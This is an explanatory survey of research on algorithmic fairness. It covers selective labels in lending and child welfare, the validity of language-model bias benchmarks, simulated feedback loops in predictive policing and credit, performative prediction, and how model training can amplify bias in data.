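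*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that testing a credit model only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate and fair it is for all applicants. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation. Selection can also happen before anyone applies. As *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) points out, a firm that women know to avoid may look fair if an analyst compares the people it hires only with those who applied.

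One response is to report the whole range of possible values. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to do this for accuracy and fairness together. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) instead uses a model to predict the missing outcomes, then uses the predictions to limit how large the true disparity can be.

To get a single figure, an analyst has to assume that the lender's past decisions depended only on facts in its files. Then approved and refused applicants with the same features x would default equally often:

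P(default | x) = P(default | x, approved).

The analyst can estimate the right-hand side from the approved applicants, or give them extra weight to represent those refused. Suppose the lender approved 10 of 40 similar applicants, and two of the 10 defaulted. With weighting, each approved applicant counts as four people, so the estimate is eight defaults among the 40. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines the two methods, so the estimate can still be right if one of the underlying models is wrong.

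Both methods fail if a loan officer approved people partly on an interview impression that no one recorded. They also need some approved applicants of every kind. The lender in the example approves nobody above its cut-off, so it has no approved applicants from that group to give extra weight.

Decisions can also change an outcome that is recorded. Staff on a child-welfare hotline want to know how likely a child is to come to harm if they do not investigate a report. Their records include children who were safer because staff investigated and offered services. A model trained on all these records may rate similar children as low-risk and recommend against investigating. If past decisions depended only on recorded facts, one solution is to train only on cases that staff did not investigate.

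*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models notice this problem when asked to write code for a risk model. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic never handled it correctly in child welfare or healthcare without guidance in the request. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In another 57% of child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not address it in the code. When the request described how past decisions affected outcomes, 448 of 450 responses handled the problem correctly.

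Users of these systems may not catch such mistakes. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

### Do tests of bias measure bias?

Researchers often compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A bias benchmark also measures a construct, so it needs the same checks as a label. One of the best known, BBQ, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, where the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

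OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the correct answer to 98% of such questions in a test by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, and it also did well on two other standard tests. The researchers then adapted a psychological test of how quickly people connect social groups with good or bad words. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, beside each. If a is the share of Julia's words that concern weddings and b is the share of Ben's words that concern the office, then

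bias = a + b − 1.

If Julia gets five wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found associations matching 19 of them. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. Most of the models also tended to assign Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings. But GPT-4 showed less bias when asked about one person at a time. For example, it usually answered yes when asked whether a female student should study science.

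These results show that a model can pass the standard tests and still follow stereotypes when it has to choose between two people, but not how often this harms anyone. Bai and colleagues note that their decision tasks closely resemble the word test, which may limit what the tasks reveal about ordinary use. The researchers also do not think a model should have no such associations, because it might then fail to recognise a stereotype. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

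In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to examine the benchmarks themselves. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models similarly, but the rankings often had little in common. A model's ranking for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its ranking for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its ranking for gender bias on another. The design of a benchmark therefore seems to affect the rankings more than which group it covers.

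Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests. This may be because a model can answer "John" to the gym question either because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly and misses that the passage doesn't give the answer. A developer who improves a model's reasoning could therefore appear to have reduced its bias. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

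Even well-made benchmarks may agree only weakly, because stereotyped answers, offensive text and unequal decisions may be separate problems that are all called bias. If so, no single score could cover them all. Benchmark results can also be unreliable. *BiAxisBias* (2026) cites several studies in which conclusions about a language model changed with the wording or format of the questions.

Many benchmarks lack the evidence needed to settle such doubts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest often cannot tell whether a small difference between two models is due to chance.

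## Mathematical models and simulations of feedback loops

Records that were accurate when an institution adopted a system can become misleading because of how the institution uses the system. Police, for example, record more crime where they patrol more. Observing such a feedback loop in a real city would take years, and researchers could not rerun those years without the software. Many therefore use mathematical models and simulations, which require assumptions about how people will respond.

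### Five kinds of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the loops in them by what a decision changes. It also links each loop to one of the sources of harm that Suresh and Guttag named.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system next time | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Representation bias |
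| Individual | What a person is really like | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions | Historical bias |
| Feature | The recorded facts about a person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score, and defaulting lowers it | Measurement bias |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate helps to cause a default | Measurement bias |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender has no repayment records for people it refused (selective labels) | Representation bias |

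Lending can involve all five at once. People may also respond deliberately, for example by opening several credit lines to raise their score without becoming better able to repay.

Feedback loops can worsen a bias or correct it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that decides which of 1,000 users should see a video. In one version, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble the users who remained. The group with less interest in the video shrank from 504 people to 89. In another version, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error disappeared as the platform recorded what those users clicked on. This kind of correction depends on users staying, because those who leave stop supplying data.

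### One officer, two areas and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the policing loop to one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded there so far. If the officer finds a crime there, it goes into the records. The aim is for each area's share of the patrols to match its share of the crime.

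Mathematicians call this kind of process a Pólya urn. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in area A and a black ball for every recorded crime in area B. The officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back, then adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime there.

Suppose first that the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either area. A few early finds in A make further visits to A more likely, and those visits produce more red balls. Each new ball changes the share of red balls less as the urn fills, so the share eventually settles, but at a random value. If the urn starts with n red balls and m black ones, the final share follows a Beta(n, m) distribution. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 600 red and 400 black, the final share is usually between 57% and 63%. So if past policing produced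 600 records in A and 400 in B, A will keep getting about 60% of the patrols, even though the two areas have the same amount of crime. On average, the loop leaves the initial disparity unchanged.

Now suppose that the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If x is A's share of the balls, and therefore of the visits, A's share of new records is

10x / [10x + 11(1 − x)].

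When the visits are evenly split, A supplies 47.6% of new records, which matches its share of the crime (10/21). But the officer then visits A less often. By the time A gets 47.6% of the visits, it supplies only 45.2% of new records, so its share keeps falling. The difference in crime reduces A's records twice, because the officer finds less on each visit to A and also goes there less often. The share can stop changing only at 0% or 100%, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it ends at 0%, with every patrol going to B even though B has only a tenth more crime.

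This result concerns the very long run. If each area starts with 100 records, A will still have about 6,600, or 40% of the total, by the time B has 10,000. With rates this close, no real police force would use the same system long enough to reach the end state.

### What residents' reports change

Residents also report crimes, wherever the officer happens to be. Give the officer's discoveries a weight of w and residents' reports a weight of 1 − w, and suppose that both reflect the true crime rates, a = 0.10 and b = 0.11. On an average day the records gain

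(1 − w)a + wax for area A, and (1 − w)b + wb(1 − x) for area B.

The patrols settle when A's share of these gains equals x. Solving for x gives the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive:

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √{[(1 + κ)/2]² − κs}.

Here s is A's fair share, 47.6%, and κ = (1 − w)(a + b) / [w(b − a)]. The number κ is large when reports, which do not depend on patrols, outweigh the difference in what patrols find.

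If discoveries and reports have equal weight, κ is 21 and x = 11 − √(121 − 10), or 46.4%. If discoveries carry nine tenths of the weight, κ is 2.33 and A's share settles at 37.6%. Reports therefore keep the patrols from all going to one area but do not completely remove the error.

How much this matters depends on where the records come from. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and officers on the scene about 6%. If officers' discoveries made up 6% of the records, A would settle at 47.5%, almost exactly its fair share. The runaway loop is more dangerous for offences that police find mainly by looking for them, such as drug possession.

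### Correcting the urn

Suppose the officer goes to A on 90% of days. Even if the two areas have equal crime, the officer will find nine times as much in A. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. New records then arrive from A at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × a and from B at 0.1 × 0.9 × b. The patrol shares cancel out, so the records reflect the ratio of a to b. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to interview. Residents' reports do not need this filter, because they do not depend on where the officer goes.

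Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents. By their estimates of drug use, the top area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Without the correction, and with an urn that lost about 1% of its balls each day, every simulated patrol was going to the top area within 1,000 days. With the correction, the patrols settled near the right share. The same correction also worked on the algorithm behind PredPol, commercial software that predicts where crime will occur, although the corrected predictions were still noisy.

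Engineers can repair this loop by filtering its input, without opening the software, which is encouraging if bias is seen as a technical defect. But the repair assumes that officers find crime and residents report it at the true rate in every area. If officers search people more aggressively in one area, the corrected system will settle on the wrong share.

### Oakland's drug records

Real police records reflect years of unequal enforcement. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared Oakland's records of drug crime with an estimate of actual drug use, which they made by combining a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

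Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm is adapted from earthquake research and treats each crime as a shock that temporarily raises the chance of more crime nearby. It would have directed patrols at black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

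In that result, the algorithm only reproduced the pattern in the records. There was no feedback loop because no patrols went out. To add one, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they fed the extra crimes back into the data, the predicted crime rate in targeted places increasingly exceeded the rate elsewhere. They had no measurement to support the 20% figure.

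PredPol objected that its predictions do not use drug offences or arrests. The Markup (2021) also pointed out that the study had not used predictions from any police department's actual system. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included reports of crimes that did not lead to an arrest. She also argued that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, because it depends only on police finding more crime where the software sends them. This defends the mechanism well, but PredPol's objection still limits how far the size of the Oakland disparity applies to burglary or car theft, which victims usually report themselves.

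### Uneven reporting in Bogotá

Victims' reports can bias the software's output even without a feedback loop. For instance, if residents report 30% of the 100 crimes in one district and 60% of the 60 crimes in another, the police see 30 crimes in the first district and 36 in the second.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulates crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 people on whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes to match the crime level in each district, then deleted some to match the district's reporting rate. When they trained prediction models on the remaining crimes, the predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting. Some moved to districts with only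 medium crime where more victims went to the police. The main prediction model was of the same type as the one that generated the crimes, so a poor choice of model does not explain the error.

The correction for the urn would not help here because it does not change what residents report. Analysts also cannot assume which groups report less. In one US study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's records with those of similar areas, but warns that an unusual pattern does not prove that crimes are missing. This evidence supports the social-conditions reading more than the urn model. Reporting depends partly on whether people trust the police,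 and software cannot recover the missing information from police records.

### Baltimore with and without predictive software

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, in which police patrol the places where past crimes were densest. The Oakland and Bogotá simulations had not tested PredPol against the simpler methods police already use. Semsar and colleagues replayed recorded crimes from Baltimore over 300 days, starting in January 2019. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood, and crimes that nobody detected or reported dropped out of the data for later days. They ran the simulation in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

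Hot-spot policing also produced racial gaps and concentrated officers in a few places. PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest average gap between black and white neighbourhoods in the number of police relative to crime. But it got worse faster on most measures. Over the 300 days, officers became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol's method, in six with hot-spot maps based on the past month, and in three with maps based on a longer history.

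The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. When Semsar and colleagues used only aggravated assaults, PredPol's method shifted patrols towards black neighbourhoods. With all recorded crimes, it shifted them towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, and mostly white areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton were among those that most often got a larger share of police than of crime. In some runs the racial gap narrowed at first, because patrols had started concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's. Semsar and colleagues suspect that longer runs would have opened a gap in the other direction.

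Semsar and colleagues chose the eight settings rather than sampling them at random from the world's police forces, so finding predictive software fairer than hot-spot maps in six of them does not mean it has a 75% chance of being fairer in practice. All eight settings also treat recorded crime as all crime and assume the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood, which the Bogotá survey contradicts. A simulation can show that a loop is possible and which conditions would strengthen it. To find out how often loops occur, researchers would have to measure those conditions in many cities, including how much more crime officers record when software sends them somewhere.

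None of these simulations allows patrols to prevent crime, which is the usual reason for sending them. If patrols do prevent crime, a heavily patrolled area may produce fewer records and then receive fewer patrols, which would dampen the loop. Akpinar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Pittsburgh where serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. About 20,000 patrols there led to four arrests, so they would have added very few arrests to any training data. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime. One in Los Angeles compared arrests by race but did not examine where patrols went after the algorithm had been in use for a long time.

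### A fairness rule that lowers credit scores

Lending decisions also change the people they affect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether a fairness rule helps a disadvantaged group after one round of loans. They suppose that a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default. If c is the gain, d is the loss and p is the chance of repayment, a loan changes the borrower's score on average by

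cp − d(1 − p).

In an invented group of 100 applicants, 10 have a 95% chance of repaying, 20 have an 80% chance and 70 have a 50% chance. Repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score and default takes away 100, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. As in the earlier example, the lender loses six units on a default and earns one on a repayment, so it profits on average only if that chance is above 86%. The table shows how the group's average score changes as the lender approves more applicants, starting with the safest.

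| Share of the group that gets loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 10% | +4.25 |
| 30% | +8.25 |
| 50% | +3.25 |
| 80% | −4.25 |

A lender that cares only about profit stops at 10%. Liu and colleagues prove that such a lender cannot lower the group's average score if every loan that is profitable on average also helps the borrower on average. But it may lend too little, as it does here.

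Now suppose there are also 900 applicants from a better-off group, 80% of whom have a 95% chance of repaying, while the rest have a 50% chance. If a rule requires equal selection rates, the lender profits most by lending to 80% of each group, because its profits from the larger group outweigh its losses on the smaller one. The smaller group, which the rule was meant to help, sees its average score fall by 4.25 points because many of its members received loans they could not repay.

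A milder increase in lending would have helped them, so the result does not rule out every fairness rule. Equal true positive rates can also help or harm, and Liu and colleagues found that neither rule is always better. They suggest that a lender could directly try to raise the group's average score while accepting a limited loss of profit. In this example, the lender would lend to 30% of the smaller group and give up 8 units of profit. It would need to know how loans affect borrowers to do this.

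The harm depends on two disputable assumptions. The main version of the model treats refusal as harmless, but someone who cannot borrow to repair a car may lose a job. It also assumes that the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying. If the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's chances, it already lends them too little, and a fairness rule helps in a wider range of cases. Because of selective labels, the lender may be unable to tell from its files whether it is making this mistake.

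Examining a single round of decisions can also miss harm that builds up over time. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lender whose system approves two groups at equal rates at launch but could lower one group's credit scores over time. A test at launch would find no disparity in selection rates.

### When users leave

The model by Liu and colleagues leaves out people who stop applying. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a model of group size in which the number of customers in the next period depends on how many stay and how many arrive:

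next period's customers = (retention rate × current customers) + new arrivals.

Suppose a voice assistant gains 100 new users a month from each of two groups. It keeps 90% of the first group's users each month, but only 80% of the second group's, because it understands them less well. The first group settles at 1,000 users and the second at 500. If the developer then retrains the assistant on its current users, it may understand the second group even less well. If that group's retention fell to 70%, it would shrink to about 333 users.

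A speech recogniser that is less accurate for non-native speakers can lose them as users and then become still less accurate for them. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues studied this problem in 2018 in systems that developers repeatedly train to minimise error, and Pagan and colleagues cite their work when explaining the speech example. The developer may not notice the problem, because average error among the remaining users can fall once the people the system served worst are no longer in the data.

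How much the smaller group shrinks depends on whether new users keep arriving. In the example, the group never disappears because 100 new people try the product every month. If the product's poor reputation also deters new users, the group can disappear from the data.

### Predictions that make themselves true

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general theory of models that change the data they predict, which they called performative prediction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the work that followed. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that arise once an institution uses it. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D. A model θ* is stable if

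θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all models θ.

In words, no other model would predict better on the data that θ* produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

A stable model can still be unfair. Suppose that in each of two groups, 10% of borrowers would default at a normal interest rate and 30% at a high one. The lender charges the high rate to any group whose predicted default rate is above 20%. Because of old records, it predicts 10% for group A and 30% for group B. Group A pays the normal rate and 10% default, while group B pays the high rate and 30% default. Both predictions are correct and stable. Comparing them with outcomes would not reveal that the lender had caused the difference.

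Perdomo and colleagues also defined an optimal model, which has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it produces. In the example, predicting 10% for both groups is optimal, because repayment is easier to predict when fewer people default. But the lender would never discover this by retraining, and would have to try charging group B the normal rate.

The feedback loop weakens if the response to predictions is gentler. Suppose instead that interest rises gradually with predicted risk, so that a group's default rate is 10% plus half the rate the lender predicted. Starting from predictions of 10% and 30%, the lender sees default rates of 15% and 25%, then 17.5% and 22.5% after retraining. The gap halves each time, and both groups approach 20%. If each extra percentage point of predicted risk added more than one point to the default rate, the gap would grow. Kehrenberg and colleagues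 generalise this condition. Repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and the data change smoothly enough in response to the model.

A feedback loop that dies down can still do harm. At 20%, half of the defaults in both groups are due to the higher interest. The basic theory also assumes that people respond to each new model as if it were the first, but a default stays on a borrower's record for years.

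Whether a prediction makes itself true also depends on what the institution does with it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two uses of risk scores in hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange extra care that prevents it. The mathematics of the two models could be much the same. This favours the social-conditions reading, because an analyst who examined only the model could not tell whether its predictions would be self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

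### Lending over thousands of rounds

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these loops in one simulated economy of 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Starting wealth is based on US income data, in which men are better off. People who repay a loan become richer, and both wealth and past approvals encourage a group to apply again. An automated lender learns by trial and error which applicants to approve, taking into account how its decisions affect later applications. The table gives average results from ten runs.

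| What the lender tries to achieve | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 |

The penalty for unequal true positive rates did little to reduce the wealth gap. The lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates, after which the penalty barely affected its decisions. But men had started out wealthier and applied more often, so they ended up with four times as many loans per person. Women gradually stopped applying, and the penalty protected only creditworthy women who still applied. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at about 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%.

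The wealth penalty looks much better, partly because it targets the same gap that Palit and colleagues use to judge the results. But it cut the lender's profit by about a third, which few commercial lenders would accept voluntarily.

Small changes in such a model can reverse a conclusion. A 2020 simulation by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues assumed that people did not change how often they applied. It found that the rule of equal true positive rates caused long-term harm to the disadvantaged group, but a lender that sought only profit did not. When Palit and colleagues let people change how often they applied in response to lending decisions, the profit-seeking lender did about as much harm. Their results also depend on the assumption that defaulting does not make a borrower poorer, so generous lending cannot do the damage that Liu and colleagues found.

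## Experiments on whether training exaggerates bias in the data

In each of those loops, a disparity grows because people act on a model's output or respond to it. A disparity can also grow earlier, during training. Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru disagreed partly about this possibility in their 2020 dispute over software that turned a photo of Barack Obama into an image of a white man.

LeCun blamed the training photographs and wrote that the same system, trained on photographs from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Gebru answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." In a tutorial quoted by VentureBeat, she had said that fairness is about society as well as data sets and mathematics. According to The Gradient, LeCun then explained that he had not meant that data were the only cause, and listed a system's features, architecture, objective and use as others. But he still called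 data the primary source of bias in modern systems, which learn their own features from raw pixels. He wrote that choosing one standard kind of network over another would not make a system favour certain types of people.

Other researchers doubted this. El Mahdi El Mhamdi suggested that even a model trained on photographs of the whole US population would make almost everyone look white if it used one common measure of error, while another measure might produce more black faces. Nobody in the exchange ran the experiment, but researchers can test the general claim by keeping the data fixed and changing the model. If the disparity changes, the data cannot be the whole explanation.

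### The same photographs and a smaller model

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, argues that some design choices do less harm than others, and that changing the design can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her case, repairing bias through data requires developers to know in advance which characteristics lead to harm and to have complete, reliable labels for them, but they seldom have either.

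Her evidence includes an experiment on compression, which developers use to fit a model onto a phone. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. They kept some networks whole and removed 95% of the weights (the numbers a network learns) from others. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table shows how often the networks labelled non-blond people as blond. Its second column is calculated from the percentage changes that the researchers report.

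| | Full network | 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Older people | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Women | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Men | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The gap between older and younger people nearly tripled, although both kinds of network were trained on the same photographs. The result for men and women is less clear. Hooker and colleagues emphasise that the false positive rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, but men still had a much lower rate than women, and the gap between them shrank slightly.

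The experiment contradicts the claim that bias comes only from data. Data still seem to matter, because compression did the most damage where examples were scarce. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs and blond women 14%. A developer could plausibly have limited the damage by adding photographs of blond men or by removing fewer weights.

### Why the most accurate guess exaggerates

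Suppose that 67% of the people cooking in a set of training images are women, and a model has to predict the sex of a cook whose face and body are hidden. If nothing else in the image helps, the model is most accurate when it always guesses "woman", which is right 67% of the time. Guessing "woman" at random for 67% of the images would match the share in the data, but would be right only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). Training for accuracy therefore produces a model that labels 100% of these cooks as women.

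Exaggerating an imbalance in the data can reduce a model's errors even when the images help it tell women from men. *The Myth of the Impartial Machine* (Parametric Press, 2019) gives an example with ten images of people cooking, eight of them women. A model that is 70% accurate gets three wrong, whereas one that always answers "woman" gets two wrong. The advantage of exaggerating is greatest when the task is hard and the data are heavily imbalanced, and it disappears if the model can recognise everyone correctly.

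Bias amplification is the amount by which a disparity in a model's outputs exceeds the one in its training data. For the cooks,

amplification = share of women in the predictions − share of women in the training data.

If the model always answers "woman", the score is 100% − 67%, or 33 percentage points. A score of zero means the model reproduces the skew in the data exactly, and a negative score means it reduces the skew.

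### The first measurements, and a correction

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to name both the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Women made up 67% of the cooks in the training data and 84% in the model's predictions on new images, an amplification of 17 percentage points. Men made up 40% of the people serving food or drink in the training data and 12% in the predictions.

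These changes were among the larger ones. Across 212 activities the average amplification was 5.0 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. In a second collection, COCO, Zhao and colleagues looked at 66 kinds of object that appear with people. The average amplification was 3.6 points, and about two thirds of the objects showed some. In both collections, amplification was stronger where the training data were more lopsided.

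Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found faults in this measure. COCO has about two and a half times as many men as women, so men can be the majority beside an object that is associated with women. For example, men appear in 71% of all the pictures but only 56% of those with ovens, yet the old measure treated ovens as a male object. When the model predicted even fewer men beside ovens, the measure recorded a reduction in bias, although the model had strengthened the link between women and ovens.

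The old measure also merged two kinds of mistake. The share of men among people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model might have seen men and wrongly reported keyboards, or seen keyboards and wrongly reported men. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two by comparing

P(model reports a keyboard | man) − P(keyboard | man)

with

P(model reports a man | keyboard) − P(man | keyboard).

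The first difference was slightly negative (0.20% − 0.32%), and the second was 8 percentage points (78% − 70%). The fault was therefore in how the model recognised sex, so improving its recognition of keyboards would not have addressed it. A developer who does not need to know anyone's sex could remove this kind of amplification entirely by no longer having the model predict it.

They also found that the model labelled 75.6% of the pictures as showing men, when the true share was 71.2%. After they moved the model's cut-off so that the two shares matched, average amplification by the old measure fell from 4.0 points to 0.1, so most of the average effect in COCO had come from leaving the cut-off at its default. This makes the original finding look less alarming, but it doesn't mean the data is to blame, because a developer chooses the cut-off.

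### Groups made from photographic negatives

Real photographs differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure what causes amplification, so *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) used artificial groups with no social meaning. The researchers took standard sets of small images, such as clothes and animals, and randomly divided the types of object into two classes. They then inverted some of the images to look like photographic negatives, and treated inverted and non-inverted images as two groups. In one version, they inverted 20% of the images in the first class and 80% in the second. Because inversion had nothing to do with the objects, they could control exactly how strongly group and class were linked.

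They changed one factor at a time and usually trained 20 models for each setting. Repetition matters because two models with equal accuracy can differ in bias by chance. Wang and Russakovsky had found that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers reported no margin of error.

| What the researchers varied | What happened to amplification |
|---|---|
| Strength of the link between group and class | None without a link, and consistent amplification when the link was partial |
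| Size of the model | Lowest at a middle size, and higher in smaller and larger models |
| Amount of training data | Lower with very little or a great deal of data than with an amount in between |
| Length of training | Strong at first, then falling, with a slight rise at the end |
| Ease of recognising the group | Dampening when the class was easier to recognise, and amplification when the group was much easier |

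The last row helps to explain the others. Inversion is easier to recognise than the object in an image, so the models relied on it early in training. They quickly became accurate on images that fitted the pattern but stayed inaccurate on the rest. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the models had to predict inversion and the objects formed the groups, early training dampened the bias instead. A small model may amplify bias because it can use only the easy clue, while a large one may do so because it can use both clues to make more confident predictions.

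Very small data sets reduced amplification, but Hall and colleagues think this was because the models failed to learn the pattern at all. Tuning for accuracy is not enough to minimise amplification, since the setting that kept it lowest penalised large weights nearly three times as heavily as the setting that gave the best accuracy.

These experiments changed one factor at a time, so they establish that model size, training time and the amount of data can each cause amplification to rise or fall. They do not show how large the effect is in a hiring or lending system, where groups differ in many ways and people act on the results. The direction of the effect may not carry over either. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) uses a simplified mathematical model in which longer training amplifies bias in large models and dampens it in small ones, whereas Hall and colleagues saw amplification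 fall and then rise slightly as they trained a single network.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies the idea to people, in software that marks the work of school pupils who are still learning English. Suppose 40 of 100 fluent pupils and 30 of 100 learners deserve a high mark. The model gives high marks to 8 fluent pupils who don't deserve them and misses 3 who do, so 45 get one. It gives high marks to 2 learners who don't deserve them and misses 10 who do, so 22 get one. The gap between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to 23, an amplification of 13. *BRIDGE the Gap* argues that this pattern of errors arises when the training data includes few learners, because training for the lowest average error gives little weight to a small group.

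### No amplification is not the same as fairness

Evidence of amplification supports the view that bias is a technical defect, because the increase arises inside the model and engineers can measure and reduce it. But removing all the amplification only returns the disparity to its level in the data. When Wang and Russakovsky applied their measure to the COMPAS scores, they found almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off, along with the large gap in false positive rates that ProPublica had reported. The scores matched the arrest records well, but the measure cannot show whether those records were fair.

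Sometimes there is no obvious baseline to correct a model towards. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Its answers amplified bias by 13.7 points relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", but dampened it by 12.5 points relative to US labour statistics. Someone has to decide whether the model should describe the present workforce or treat the sexes alike, and the social-conditions reading emphasises choices of this kind.

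### Image generators and the wording of captions

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, a widely used system that generates images from written prompts. It compared the system's images with training images whose captions named the same occupation. Stable Diffusion appeared to amplify the link between gender and occupation by 12.57% on average, but much of this arose because the training captions often mentioned gender, while the researchers' prompts did not.

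A generator can seem to exaggerate bias when users' prompts differ from many of the training captions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training images whose captions mention an engineer, 300 are captioned "female engineer" and show women. The other 700 captions say only "engineer", and 70 of those images show women. Women therefore appear in 37% of all the images but in only 10% of those with the plain caption. A generator that perfectly learned which images go with which captions would show women 10% of the time when a user typed "engineer". It would seem to exaggerate bias by 27 points if compared with all the training images, but it would match the images with similar captions.

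The correction matters to a developer who wants to know the cause of the imbalance, but a user who types "engineer" still gets pictures of nine men for every woman.

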